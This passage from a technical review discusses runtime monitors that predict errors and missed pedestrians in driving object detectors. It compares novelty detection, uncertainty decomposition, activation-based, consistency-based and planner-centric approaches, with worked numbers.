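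The main experiment used three familiar datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers). Guérin and colleagues paired each with nine OOD sets, for a total of 27:

- three sets of images from other datasets, with classes the network did not know
- three copies of the test images with changed brightness, blur or coarser pixels
- three copies with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make the network fail.

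The experiments used two network designs, DenseNet and ResNet, which gave 54 combinations. On the 18 combinations with new classes, the perfect novelty detector had a median recall below 0.93 for errors, so in at least half of them it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. Recall was lower still for altered images and attacks. Precision was 1 for new classes, because the classifier is always wrong about a class it does not have. Precision was clearly lower for the other OOD sets, because the classifier was still right on many of the rejected images.

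They also compared six real monitors, including softmax, energy and the Mahalanobis distance, on both tasks, and the rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which flags inputs whose features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OOD images. Researchers who choose a monitor by its OOD results may therefore miss the one that is best at catching errors.

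Outside-the-Box also improved when the researchers fitted its boxes without the training images that the classifier got wrong. These images were often outliers that stretched the boxes. Leaving them out raised average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77, while average precision stayed at 0.68. The gain is small, but the change takes almost no extra effort.

All of these networks classified small images, and none detected objects on a road. The recall figures also depend on how many familiar and unfamiliar images the test contains. If the CIFAR-10 classifier that is wrong on 6.3% of familiar images were also wrong on every image of a new class, a perfect novelty detector would catch 94% of the errors in a test with equal numbers of both. If only one image in 100 showed a new class, the detector would catch 14%.

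### How the mix of inputs changes the result

Let u be the share of unfamiliar frames, e_u the error rate on them and e_f the error rate on familiar frames. A perfect novelty detector then catches this share of all errors:

recall = u · e_u / [u · e_u + (1 − u) · e_f].

Suppose a car records 10,000 frames, of which 5% are unfamiliar. The detector makes an error on 4% of familiar frames and 30% of unfamiliar ones:

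| | Output right | Output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar frames | 9,120 | 380 | 9,500 |
| Unfamiliar frames | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Total | 9,470 | 530 | 10,000 |

The perfect novelty detector flags the 500 unfamiliar frames. It catches 150 of the 530 errors, or 28%, and rejects 350 correct outputs. A failure predictor that also flags 500 frames would catch more errors if more than 30% of its flags were right.

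The result changes greatly with the share of unfamiliar frames, even though the detector and its error rates stay the same:

| Unfamiliar frames | Errors caught | Errors missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 396 | 7% |
| 5% | 150 | 380 | 28% |
| 20% | 600 | 320 | 65% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 200 | 88% |

Tests with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs make novelty detection look much more useful than it would be on an ordinary drive, where most frames are presumably familiar.

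The flag does not establish the cause of an error either. Even at the 4% error rate for familiar frames, the detector would have made about 20 of the 150 errors on unfamiliar frames, and nothing in a single flagged frame shows whether its error is one of them.

### Reasons to keep novelty detection

A failure predictor that learns from examples needs examples of the object detector's mistakes, and an accurate network makes few mistakes on its training data. The ResNet that Guérin and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 got only 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. A novelty detector can instead be fitted to the training inputs alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that needs no OOD examples in training and no extra computation while the car is driving.

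Flagging is easiest to justify for novel objects, such as a deer, because the flag never rejects a correct label. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) want a driving system to alert the driver and hand over control when it meets an object or scene it has never seen and cannot make a safe decision about. Nitsch and colleagues would use the flag to trigger a safe fallback mode.

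Novelty also matters when the output is correct. Engineers measure error rates on familiar test data, so these rates are a poor guide to kinds of scenes missing from that data. A failure predictor has the same weakness, because it too may have learned only from familiar errors.

Showing the network outliers during training does not reliably solve the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "other" that contained cups and skyscrapers. The classifier put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines. They also found that outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a set of outlier images, reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. In driving, this training might help a monitor recognise more novel objects but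 make the detector worse in fog.

### Testing for errors and novelty together

Using one score for both tasks goes back at least to Hendrycks and Gimpel, who asked whether the highest softmax probability could reveal wrong answers and OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.93 for separating right answers from wrong ones and 0.95 for separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes. On CIFAR-100, the values were 0.87 and 0.91. The probabilities were useful for ranking but far too high as estimates of accuracy. Wrong answers on CIFAR-10 had an average top probability of 80%.

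Research on the two tasks then largely separated. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that researchers usually present OOD detection as a way to catch a classifier's failures but test only whether a monitor recognises images from another dataset. They propose scoring every monitor by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To calculate it, evaluators rank the classifier's outputs by the monitor's score, accept them one by one starting with the most trusted, and average the error rates among the accepted outputs across all steps.

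Suppose five outputs, in order of score, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The error rates after each output are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average, the AURC, is about 0.20. Ranking both errors last would reduce it to 0.13. Making fewer errors also lowers the AURC, so a monitor cannot score well just because its classifier makes many errors that are easy to spot.

Jaeger and colleagues compared monitors from the separate fields on several datasets. For a transformer classifier trained on CIFAR-100, softmax and the Mahalanobis distance had these AURC values, multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better):

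| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Known classes, unfamiliar subtypes | 70.0 | 158 |
| Known classes, corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

The Mahalanobis distance was better only on two of the three sets with new classes. Across the study, no published method consistently beat the softmax baselines over a realistic range of failures. Methods from OOD research did best on images very unlike the training data. Three methods designed to predict errors also did poorly on harder datasets and on other kinds of shift.

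The study found that softmax sometimes looks worse than it is because 32-bit arithmetic can round very high probabilities to exactly 1, which puts many outputs in a tie. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding errors affected 82% of the outputs. With 64-bit arithmetic, the AURC fell from 3.5 to 0.95.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, give the two tasks separate scores and thresholds. The system accepts an output only if the novelty score marks the input as familiar and the softmax score marks the answer as reliable. Errors on familiar images and all accepted OOD images count as failures. Compared with softmax alone, adding the best novelty score for each test improved the two-score version of AURC by this much:

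| Training data | New classes similar to the known ones | Very different images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3% | 15% |
| ImageNet | 6% | 21% |

A deer on an ordinary street is probably closer to the similar kind, where the gain is small.

The two-score measure can never be worse than the one-score measure, because it uses the best pair of thresholds for the test images, and one threshold can always be set to accept everything. A real system's thresholds have to be chosen beforehand. In a fairer test, the researchers chose them using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data and then tested on handwritten digits. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 24.4 with softmax alone, 24.9 with a novelty score alone and 26.0 with both. Choosing the thresholds on the test images would have raised the F1 score for both to 31.9, a larger gain than adding the second score gave.

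Shin and Kim ask what a distance in feature space can add to softmax when the goal is to catch errors. The highest softmax probability is a single number, so at any given input, small changes to the features affect it in only one direction. For a network with 768 features, that leaves 767 directions in which the features can change slightly with almost no effect on the score. Much of what ordinary distances measure, however, is how well the classes separate, and softmax already reflects that. Their method, CANARY, removes this overlap in four steps:

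1. It takes the features of correctly classified training images and removes the 512 main directions of variation.
2. For a new image, it measures the distance from what remains to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class.
3. It converts this distance and the softmax score into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images.
4. It adds the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight chosen on familiar validation images.

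Across five networks and many kinds of altered or unusual images, CANARY matched or improved on softmax in 382 of 385 comparisons. The gains were largest on naturally unusual photographs and on networks whose softmax score was weak. The gains were only 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points for two versions of the same transformer. An input's distance from the training data can therefore help predict errors, but mostly as a small correction to the classifier's own confidence.

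These studies all test image classifiers, which output class scores for every input. A detector that misses a pedestrian may return no box for that person, leaving no softmax score to check. Monitors for missed objects need other signals, such as the detector's internal features.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Another approach tries to tell the causes of an error apart by separating two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, for example when a distant figure could equally be a pedestrian or a cyclist, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data can reduce it. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes epistemic uncertainty as the kind that usually matters for finding out-of-distribution inputs. If a monitor could measure both, a high aleatoric value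 might point to a familiar but ambiguous scene, and a high epistemic value to an unfamiliar one.

The usual method compares several networks, called an ensemble. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the mathematics. The entropy of a prediction p, in bits, is

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k.

It is 0 when the prediction is certain and 1 when two classes are equally likely. For M networks with predictions p₁ to p_M and average prediction p̄,

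H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions stands for aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, is called the mutual information. It measures how much the networks disagree and stands for epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two networks classify a figure as a pedestrian or a cyclist. If both answer 50/50, the average is also 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is 1 bit as well, so I = 1 − 1 = 0. If one is certain of "pedestrian" and the other is certain of "cyclist", the average is again 50/50, but each network's own entropy is 0, so I = 1 − 0 = 1. The table adds two other cases:

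| Probability of "pedestrian" from each network | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average prediction is the same in the first three rows, so a monitor that used only the average could not distinguish them. In the last row, both networks are certain that the deer is a cyclist, so all three values are zero even though the object is novel.

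Wimmer and colleagues accept the equation but doubt that its parts properly measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A common way to represent complete ignorance is a set of networks whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, yet their mutual information is only about 0.28 bits, far less than for two networks that contradict each other with certainty. The aleatoric part is also unreliable when epistemic uncertainty is high, because it is computed by averaging over the networks' own predictions, which may be wrong. Ensembles of large networks usually have only five to ten members, so the estimate of disagreement is rough.

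Epistemic uncertainty also differs from novelty. The three KITTI detectors described earlier disagreed about people in familiar scenes, so an ensemble of them would show epistemic uncertainty there. It might show none on the 27 pedestrians that all three missed. Li, Lu and colleagues add that epistemic uncertainty would vanish with unlimited familiar data, but novel objects would still exist. In their experiment with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made a method based on epistemic uncertainty worse at finding unfamiliar images.

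### Whether the two can be separated in practice

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), the largest comparison, tested 19 methods, 12 of which produce a range of predictions that the equation above can split. On ImageNet, the aleatoric and epistemic values for each of the 12 had a rank correlation of at least 0.78, where 1 means that they put the images in exactly the same order. The two values therefore carried much the same information.

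Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so networks learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier. The distance was best at recognising corrupted images and was unrelated to disagreement among human annotators, as one would want from a measure of novelty alone.

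That result is weaker than it looks because the researchers had tuned the distance on corruptions of the same strength as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared when they used stronger ones. The distance also could not separate right from wrong answers on familiar images, so it would have to be combined with a failure predictor.

Other experiments mostly agree. Jaeger and colleagues expected mutual information to do better than average entropy under shift, but it did not. Valdenegro-Toro's *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) found that aleatoric estimates were unreliable on OOD inputs and that, of the methods tested, ensembles best separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, concludes from such evidence that an exact split is impossible. The split may be harder in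 large models. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes how epistemic uncertainty can vanish as networks grow, so that total uncertainty mostly follows the aleatoric part.

Evidence from object detectors is scarce and looks more favourable at first. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from a detector's internal features. On 2,878 detections from a video in MOT17, a pedestrian-tracking dataset, the correlation between the two estimates was only 0.048. Aleatoric uncertainty correlated with the size of the error (0.48), and epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.57 for the smallest version of YOLOv8 to 0.24 for the largest.

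A low correlation shows that the epistemic and aleatoric values differ, but not that either measures novelty. Random numbers would also have a correlation near zero with the aleatoric values. A convincing test would add novel objects and unfamiliar conditions, then check whether only the epistemic value rises. The 2,878 detections also leave out every pedestrian without a box.

Lust and Condurache use "aleatoric" for uncertainty about the available training sample, including gaps in its coverage, which most authors would call epistemic. They also say that it is often impossible in practice to decide which kind of uncertainty caused a particular misclassification, and that most methods therefore measure the two together.

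## Monitors that predict missed and wrong detections

A monitor can use a detected box's score, size and position to judge whether the detection is correct. One method in a survey by Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, predicts each box's IoU with the real object. This approach doesn't work for a missed pedestrian, who has no box or score to check.

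The confidence scores of the other boxes in a frame are little help in finding missed objects. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz and colleagues tested whether a low top confidence score could identify lidar frames with a missed road user. The AUROC was 0.436, which is worse than chance, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which usually raises the top score.

Lowering the confidence threshold recovers some missed objects, but the right threshold changes with the conditions. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, tested a traffic-sign detector that missed 25% of signs in normal images, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. Reducing the miss rate to 25% in rain or fog would have required accepting every box the detector proposed.

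Ground truth isn't available while the car is driving, so monitors have to find errors indirectly. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four ways to do this: comparing the output with a redundant source such as another sensor, checking it against knowledge such as the laws of motion, comparing outputs over time, and examining the network's internal values. Most monitors for missed objects use the network's internal values, disagreement between frames or cameras, or a second model.

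### Traces of a missed object

When the sign detector missed a sign, its feature maps usually still had high values, or activations, at the sign's position. This fits the earlier finding on COCO that detectors often have a good box on a missed object but score it as background. The monitor in *Did You Miss the Sign?* uses these traces in four steps:

1. It takes one of the detector's feature maps and keeps the highest value at each position.
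2. It groups the strongest positions into regions and ignores areas where the detector has already returned a box.
3. For each remaining region, it collects the highest value in each of 4,640 feature channels.
4. A small classifier decides whether the region contains a missed sign.

Rahman and colleagues trained the detector and the monitor on Belgian images. With the monitor set to find 80% of the signs the detector missed, 90% of its alarms were correct on normal Belgian images, 89% in simulated rain and 77% in simulated fog. On German images, 91% were correct.

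The 80% covers only signs that produced a strong region in the feature map, so the monitor probably finds a smaller share of all missed signs.

### Judging a whole frame from activations

Most later monitors give one verdict per frame. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, train and test such monitors in four stages:

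1. Split a driving dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and train the detector on the first part.
2. Run the detector on the other two parts. For each image, store the activations from the last layer of the backbone, and label the image "error" if its mAP is below 0.5.
3. Train the monitor to predict the label from the activations, using the validation images because the detector makes few errors on its training images.
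4. Measure how well it predicts the labels of the test images.

The researchers' own version first sets the weakest activations to zero, removing the weakest 75% on BDD100K and 90% on KITTI. A small image network, ResNet-18, then classifies the remaining pattern as "error" or "no error". They borrowed this pruning step from novelty detection, where simpler activation patterns had made unfamiliar images easier to detect.

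### How the label can hide a miss

The monitor can only learn to predict what is labeled as an error. Suppose a frame contains six vehicles and two pedestrians, and the detector finds everything except the pedestrian by the parked van. With no false detections, the average precision is 1 for vehicles and 0.5 for people. The mAP is 0.75, so the frame is labeled "no error". A second frame contains only three cars, two of them small and distant. If the detector misses those two, the mAP is about 0.33 and the frame is labeled "error".

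Yatbaz and colleagues show a real case in which Faster R-CNN missed a cyclist whom the car could have hit, yet the frame counted as free of errors. They had set the limit at 0.5 to tolerate misses of small or distant objects. Raising the limit makes the monitor's task harder. With YOLOv8 on KITTI, the AUROC fell from 0.950 at a limit of 0.4 to 0.920 at 0.5, 0.841 at 0.6 and 0.638 at 0.7. A monitor can therefore look better because only gross failures count as errors, so AUROC values based on different labels are not comparable.

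Keser and Knoll label a frame as an error if the detector misses even one road user. This label covers the pedestrian by the van, but it also depends heavily on the number of objects in the frame. If a detector has a 5% chance of missing each object, independently of the others, a frame with two objects has a 10% chance of containing a miss and a frame with 20 objects has a 64% chance. A monitor could therefore do fairly well by estimating how crowded the scene is. Neither Keser and Knoll nor *TRIM*, which uses a similar label, compares its monitor with a simple count of objects.

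### Results within and across datasets

Yatbaz and colleagues also tested a simpler monitor from earlier work, which reduces each feature channel to its mean, maximum and standard deviation. The table gives each monitor's AUROC, first when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, then when it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other. FCOS is a one-stage detector.

| Test images | Detector | Pruned activations, same dataset | Pruned activations, other dataset | Channel statistics, same dataset | Channel statistics, other dataset |
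|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | FCOS | 0.810 | 0.500 | 0.837 | 0.575 |
| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 0.768 | 0.433 | 0.825 | 0.657 |
| BDD100K | YOLOv8 | 0.818 | 0.516 | 0.769 | 0.525 |
| KITTI | FCOS | 0.841 | 0.474 | 0.832 | 0.614 |
| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.830 | 0.640 | 0.840 | 0.585 |
| KITTI | YOLOv8 | 0.920 | 0.535 | 0.901 | 0.673 |

Within a dataset, the simpler monitor had the higher AUROC in three of the six cases. The researchers prefer the pruned version because it missed fewer errors on BDD100K at the chosen threshold. It missed 11% of FCOS's errors, compared with 20% for the simpler monitor, and 17% of Faster R-CNN's, compared with 35%. With YOLOv8 on BDD100K, the two missed about the same share, 33% and 32%. On KITTI, the pruned version missed 49% of FCOS's errors.

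Across datasets, the pruned version performed close to chance in most cases. With FCOS it missed no errors in either direction, but only because it flagged nearly every frame. The channel statistics remained somewhat useful, perhaps because they contain less dataset-specific detail.

A new city can therefore make both the detector worse and the monitor unreliable. Some of the drop may instead come from differences between detectors, since the paper does not state which version of the detector produced the activations in the tests across datasets. If each dataset had its own fine-tuned detector, the same channel could represent different features in each one.

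### Using several layers

The last layer of the backbone mostly describes what kind of scene the image shows, while earlier layers keep more of the fine detail needed to detect small objects. Layer Feature Attention, which Keser and Knoll published in June 2026, uses all four stages of the backbone. It averages each channel over the whole image, which gives lists of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, and converts the four lists to the same length. A small transformer then weighs the lists against each other, and a classifier predicts whether the detector missed an object in the frame.

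Keser and Knoll compared it with monitors that use only the last layer:

| Dataset | Detector | AUROC, four layers | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, last layer pruned | Errors missed, four layers | Errors missed, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | DETR | 0.912 | 0.891 | 0.887 | 21% | 6% |
| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.842 | 0.793 | 0.772 | 20% | 20% |
| BDD100K | DETR | 0.805 | 0.774 | 0.770 | 13% | 33% |
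| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 0.716 | 0.697 | 0.699 | 3% | 4% |

The four-layer monitor ranks frames better in every case, though the gain on BDD100K is only two to three points. The shares of missed errors are harder to interpret because Keser and Knoll do not report how many good frames each monitor flagged. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.716 that misses only 3% of errors must raise many false alarms.

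About half of the gain on KITTI with Faster R-CNN came from the extra layers alone. Joining the four lists raised the AUROC from 0.793 to 0.821, and the transformer raised it to 0.842. The most useful layer differed between datasets. The second stage received half of the weight on KITTI, and the third received two thirds on BDD100K. Keser and Knoll suggest that deeper features are more stable under BDD100K's varied light and weather. They trained and tested each monitor on the same dataset, so their results do not show whether the extra layers help in a new place.

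They attribute some false alarms on KITTI to missing labels. In their two examples, the detector had found distant vehicles and a bicycle that the annotators had not labeled. But the alarms would still be false with complete labels, because the detector had not missed those objects.

*TRIM* (October 2026) reduces each channel of a lidar detector's activations to five statistics and classifies a sequence of four frames recorded over 1.5 seconds. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704.

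In *TRIM*, another version of the monitor predicted errors half a second ahead (AUROC 0.697) about as well as errors in the current frame (0.692). A monitor that recognised individual misses should do better on the current frame, which suggests that this one mostly responds to lasting properties of the scene, such as crowding or sparse lidar returns. The scores could also be similar because the same object stays undetected for several frames.

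### Disagreement between frames and cameras

An older approach needs no access to the detector's internal values. If a detector finds a car in one frame and not in the next, the car has probably not vanished. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, use two checks of this kind:

- Over time, a tracking program follows each detected car from frame to frame. If it places a car where the detector has no box with an IoU of at least 0.5, that position becomes a possible miss.
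- Between two cameras mounted side by side, the program estimates how far each object shifts from one image to the other. It moves the boxes from the right image into the left one, and any box without a partner becomes a possible miss.

Many of these disagreements are harmless. The tracker may have drifted, the box in the other image may be false, or the car may be hidden from one camera. A second program therefore evaluates each possible miss using 11 or 12 features, including its position, size and overlap with nearby boxes.

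The researchers trained everything, including three detectors, on images from a computer game and then tested on KITTI. The table shows the average precision of the proposed misses with and without the second program:

| Detector | Over time, unfiltered | Over time, filtered | Two cameras, unfiltered | Two cameras, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
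| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Disagreement was most reliable for RRC, the most accurate of the three detectors. The two checks mostly found different errors. For RRC, the check over time found 1,335 misses and the check between cameras found 1,509, but only 493 appeared in both sets.

These scores cover only the cars that one of the checks proposed. A car that the detector never finds in any frame or camera causes no disagreement, which Ramanagopal and colleagues name as a limit of the method. At first, an undetected pedestrian who steps out from behind a van causes no disagreement either, because the tracker has no earlier detection to follow. If the detector finds the person ten frames later, the check can show that the detections were inconsistent, but the car may already have hit the person.

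### A second network that looks for misses

A monitor can also take the image itself as input. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, train a second network to draw boxes around only the cars that a given detector misses. They object to hand-picked features because, for each of two detectors, more than 28% of the misses they examined had none of the usual explanations: heavy occlusion, truncation, a distance of at least 50 metres, or a height of at most 25 pixels.

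On KITTI, the second network found 88% of the missed cars, and 82% of its boxes were correct. This result would be worse in use, for two reasons. The detector was an SSD trained on everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC, and it missed 13,265 cars in 5,184 images. The second network was trained on KITTI, so it could find many of these cars just because it was better suited to the data. The test also used only images with at least one missed car, so it did not measure false alarms on images where the detector had found every car.

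Engineers could just as well treat such a network as a second detector and merge the two lists of boxes. Doing this on nuScenes, which neither network had been trained on, raised the F1 score for cars by 8.2 points.

### Comparing a detector with a general image model

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (KGFP), from March 2026, compares a detector's features with those of a model that was not trained to detect anything. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), the paper's authors, use YOLOv8 as the detector and DINO, a network that learned general visual features from unlabelled images. Their monitor works as follows:

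1. It combines YOLOv8's feature maps at three resolutions, and lets them draw on DINO's description of the whole image.
2. It converts the combined features into a list of 64 numbers, a, and DINO's description into another list of 64 numbers, b.
3. It calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists, (a · b) / (|a| |b|).
4. If the cosine is below 0.843, which corresponds to an angle of more than about 32 degrees, it rejects the image.

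The monitor learns to give a small angle to images in which YOLOv8 found every person and a large angle to the rest. Two random lists of 64 numbers are usually almost at right angles, so an input that produces meaningless features should lead to a rejection by default.

The researchers compared KGFP with three novelty detectors that also use YOLOv8's features. GRAM checks how the feature channels vary together, KNN measures the distance to nearby training images, and ViM measures the part of the features that lies outside the training data's main directions. Each served as a gate that accepts or rejects whole images. The table gives the percentage of people that YOLOv8 found in the accepted images:

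| Test images | No gate | KGFP | GRAM | KNN | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3 | 84.5 | 65.4 | 65.1 | 65.5 |
| Bad weather | 66.1 | 71.4 | 67.8 | 68.3 | 67.3 |
| Cartoons | 13.2 | 19.3 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Sketches | 24.9 | 29.5 | 26.0 | 32.7 | 34.1 |
| Paintings | 29.7 | 36.2 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 32.3 |
| Handmade objects | 31.5 | 37.0 | 31.5 | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Tattoos | 9.5 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 11.2 |
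| Average without COCO | 29.1 | 34.2 | 29.8 | 32.8 | 32.4 |

On familiar COCO images, the novelty detectors were barely better than no gate, and their AUROC for recognising images with a missed person was at most 0.543. KGFP reached 0.929. This agrees with the argument that even a perfect novelty detector misses errors on familiar input. On sketches and handmade objects, where an unusual appearance often goes with a miss, at least one novelty detector did better than KGFP. KGFP's own AUROC fell to 0.803 on the six unfamiliar sets. (The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% on new kinds of image as well, but its results table gives 34.2%.)

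The comparison favours KGFP because it was trained on examples of YOLOv8's failures, while the novelty detectors were trained only on images on which YOLOv8 had succeeded. An ordinary classifier trained with the same failure labels reached 69.1% on COCO using only DINO's features and 83.7% using both DINO's and YOLOv8's. KGFP's use of an angle instead of a trained classifier therefore added less than one point. Most of the gain came from combining the two sets of features and training on failures.

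Zimmermann and colleagues do not report how many images each gate rejects. They set each threshold to reject 5% of the images on which YOLOv8 had found everyone, but gates can differ greatly in how many other images they reject. If half of the images contain a missed person, a gate that catches 70% of these rejects 37.5% of all images, while a gate no better than chance rejects 5%. Recall among accepted images can also rise because the gate rejects crowded images, which contain many of the people who are hard to detect. The researchers kept the thresholds from COCO for the unfamiliar sets, where the rejection rate for images on which YOLOv8 found everyone may no longer be 5%.

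None of these images come from a driving dataset, and apart from bad weather, the unfamiliar sets are unlike anything a car's camera normally records. The monitor also has to run DINO alongside the detector, and the researchers have not yet measured the delay this adds.

### What an alarm costs

In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose judging a monitor by three quantities. Safety gain is the benefit from the errors it catches, residual hazard is the danger from those it misses, and availability cost is the loss of performance it causes. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies these measures to a driving monitor and points out that every unnecessary intervention makes the perception system less available.

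*TRIM* reports enough detail to estimate the trade-off in frames. Its test set has 918 frames with a missed road user and 5,101 without:

| Share of error frames caught | Error frames caught | Error frames missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 459 | 459 | 1,219 | 27% |
| 80% | 734 | 184 | 2,561 | 22% |
| 90% | 826 | 92 | 3,275 | 20% |
| 95% | 872 | 46 | 3,872 | 18% |

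Since 15% of all frames contain an error, a frame that raises an alarm at the last setting is only slightly more likely to contain one than the average frame. A car that handed control to the driver at every alarm would do so on nearly four frames in five. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend *TRIM* as a lightweight additional signal to combine with other evidence.

Combining monitors catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested this on camera images for aircraft landing, where a small YOLOv5 detector made errors on about 20% of images. Together, a check of operating conditions, a novelty detector and a failure predictor rejected about half of the sources of error but reduced availability by about 0.3.

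A frame-level alarm also does not give the position of the missed object. The planning software can slow the car, but it cannot steer around a pedestrian without knowing where the pedestrian is, and the missed object may instead be a truck parked 45 metres ahead. The sign monitor, the consistency checks and the network by Yang and colleagues do give a position, but each depends on some trace of the object, either in the detector's features, in another view or in the image as the second network processes it.

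Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove some false alarms but delay the car's response. Cheng and colleagues warn that if the alarm comes too long after the error, even full braking may not prevent a collision. At 50 km/h and ten frames per second, a car that waits for ten consecutive alarms travels 14 metres before it reacts.

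## Which errors endanger the vehicle

A missed truck parked 45 metres ahead and a missed pedestrian a few steps from the bumper each count as one false negative. Whether a miss leads to a collision depends on where the object is, how fast the car is going, how long the miss lasts and what the car would otherwise have done.

Suppose a pedestrian stands in the car's lane 40 metres ahead, and the detector misses them for one second. The car then takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s².

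| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance left after the miss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 26 m | stops in time |
| 60 km/h | 28 m | 23 m | hits the pedestrian, but would have stopped without the miss |
| 80 km/h | 46 m | 18 m | hits the pedestrian, and could not have stopped anyway |

Failing to detect the pedestrian matters most at 60 km/h. At 80 km/h the car would hit the pedestrian either way, and the failure only makes the impact harder. If the pedestrian were standing on the far pavement, the car would drive on at any of these speeds, whether or not the detector found them.

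False detections are dangerous mainly when they make the car brake unnecessarily. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) calculate in *MTBF Model for AVs* that at 130 km/h, one second of needless emergency braking causes a severe collision only if the car behind is following at less than 20 metres.

### Scoring a detector by the change in the plan

mAP takes none of this into account. A false car directly ahead lowers it about as much as a false car 30 metres behind. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, score detections by their effect on a planner instead:

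1. They train a neural network on recorded driving to predict where a car will be over about the next four seconds, given a map and the boxes around it.
2. They run this planner once with the ground-truth boxes and once with the detector's boxes. Each run gives every position x on a grid a probability, p(x) with the true boxes and q(x) with the detector's.
3. For each moment in the future they calculate the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)], and add up the results.

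The sum is the planning KL-divergence (PKL). It is zero if the detector's boxes lead to the same plan as the true ones, and higher values are worse. In a simplified example, the planner chooses only between stopping and driving on. With a pedestrian in the lane, it gives stopping a probability of 90%. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the probability falls to 10%, and the divergence is 1.76. Missing a pedestrian on the pavement might lower the probability of stopping from 10% to 8%, a divergence of 0.003.

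To test PKL, Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles at a time from the true boxes in nuScenes. PKL got worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast. NDS, the benchmark's own score, stayed roughly the same. It combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed. Philion and colleagues also asked online workers which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, using cases that PKL and NDS ranked differently. The workers' choices matched the PKL ranking in 79% of 730 responses, though some of their comments suggest they misunderstood the task.

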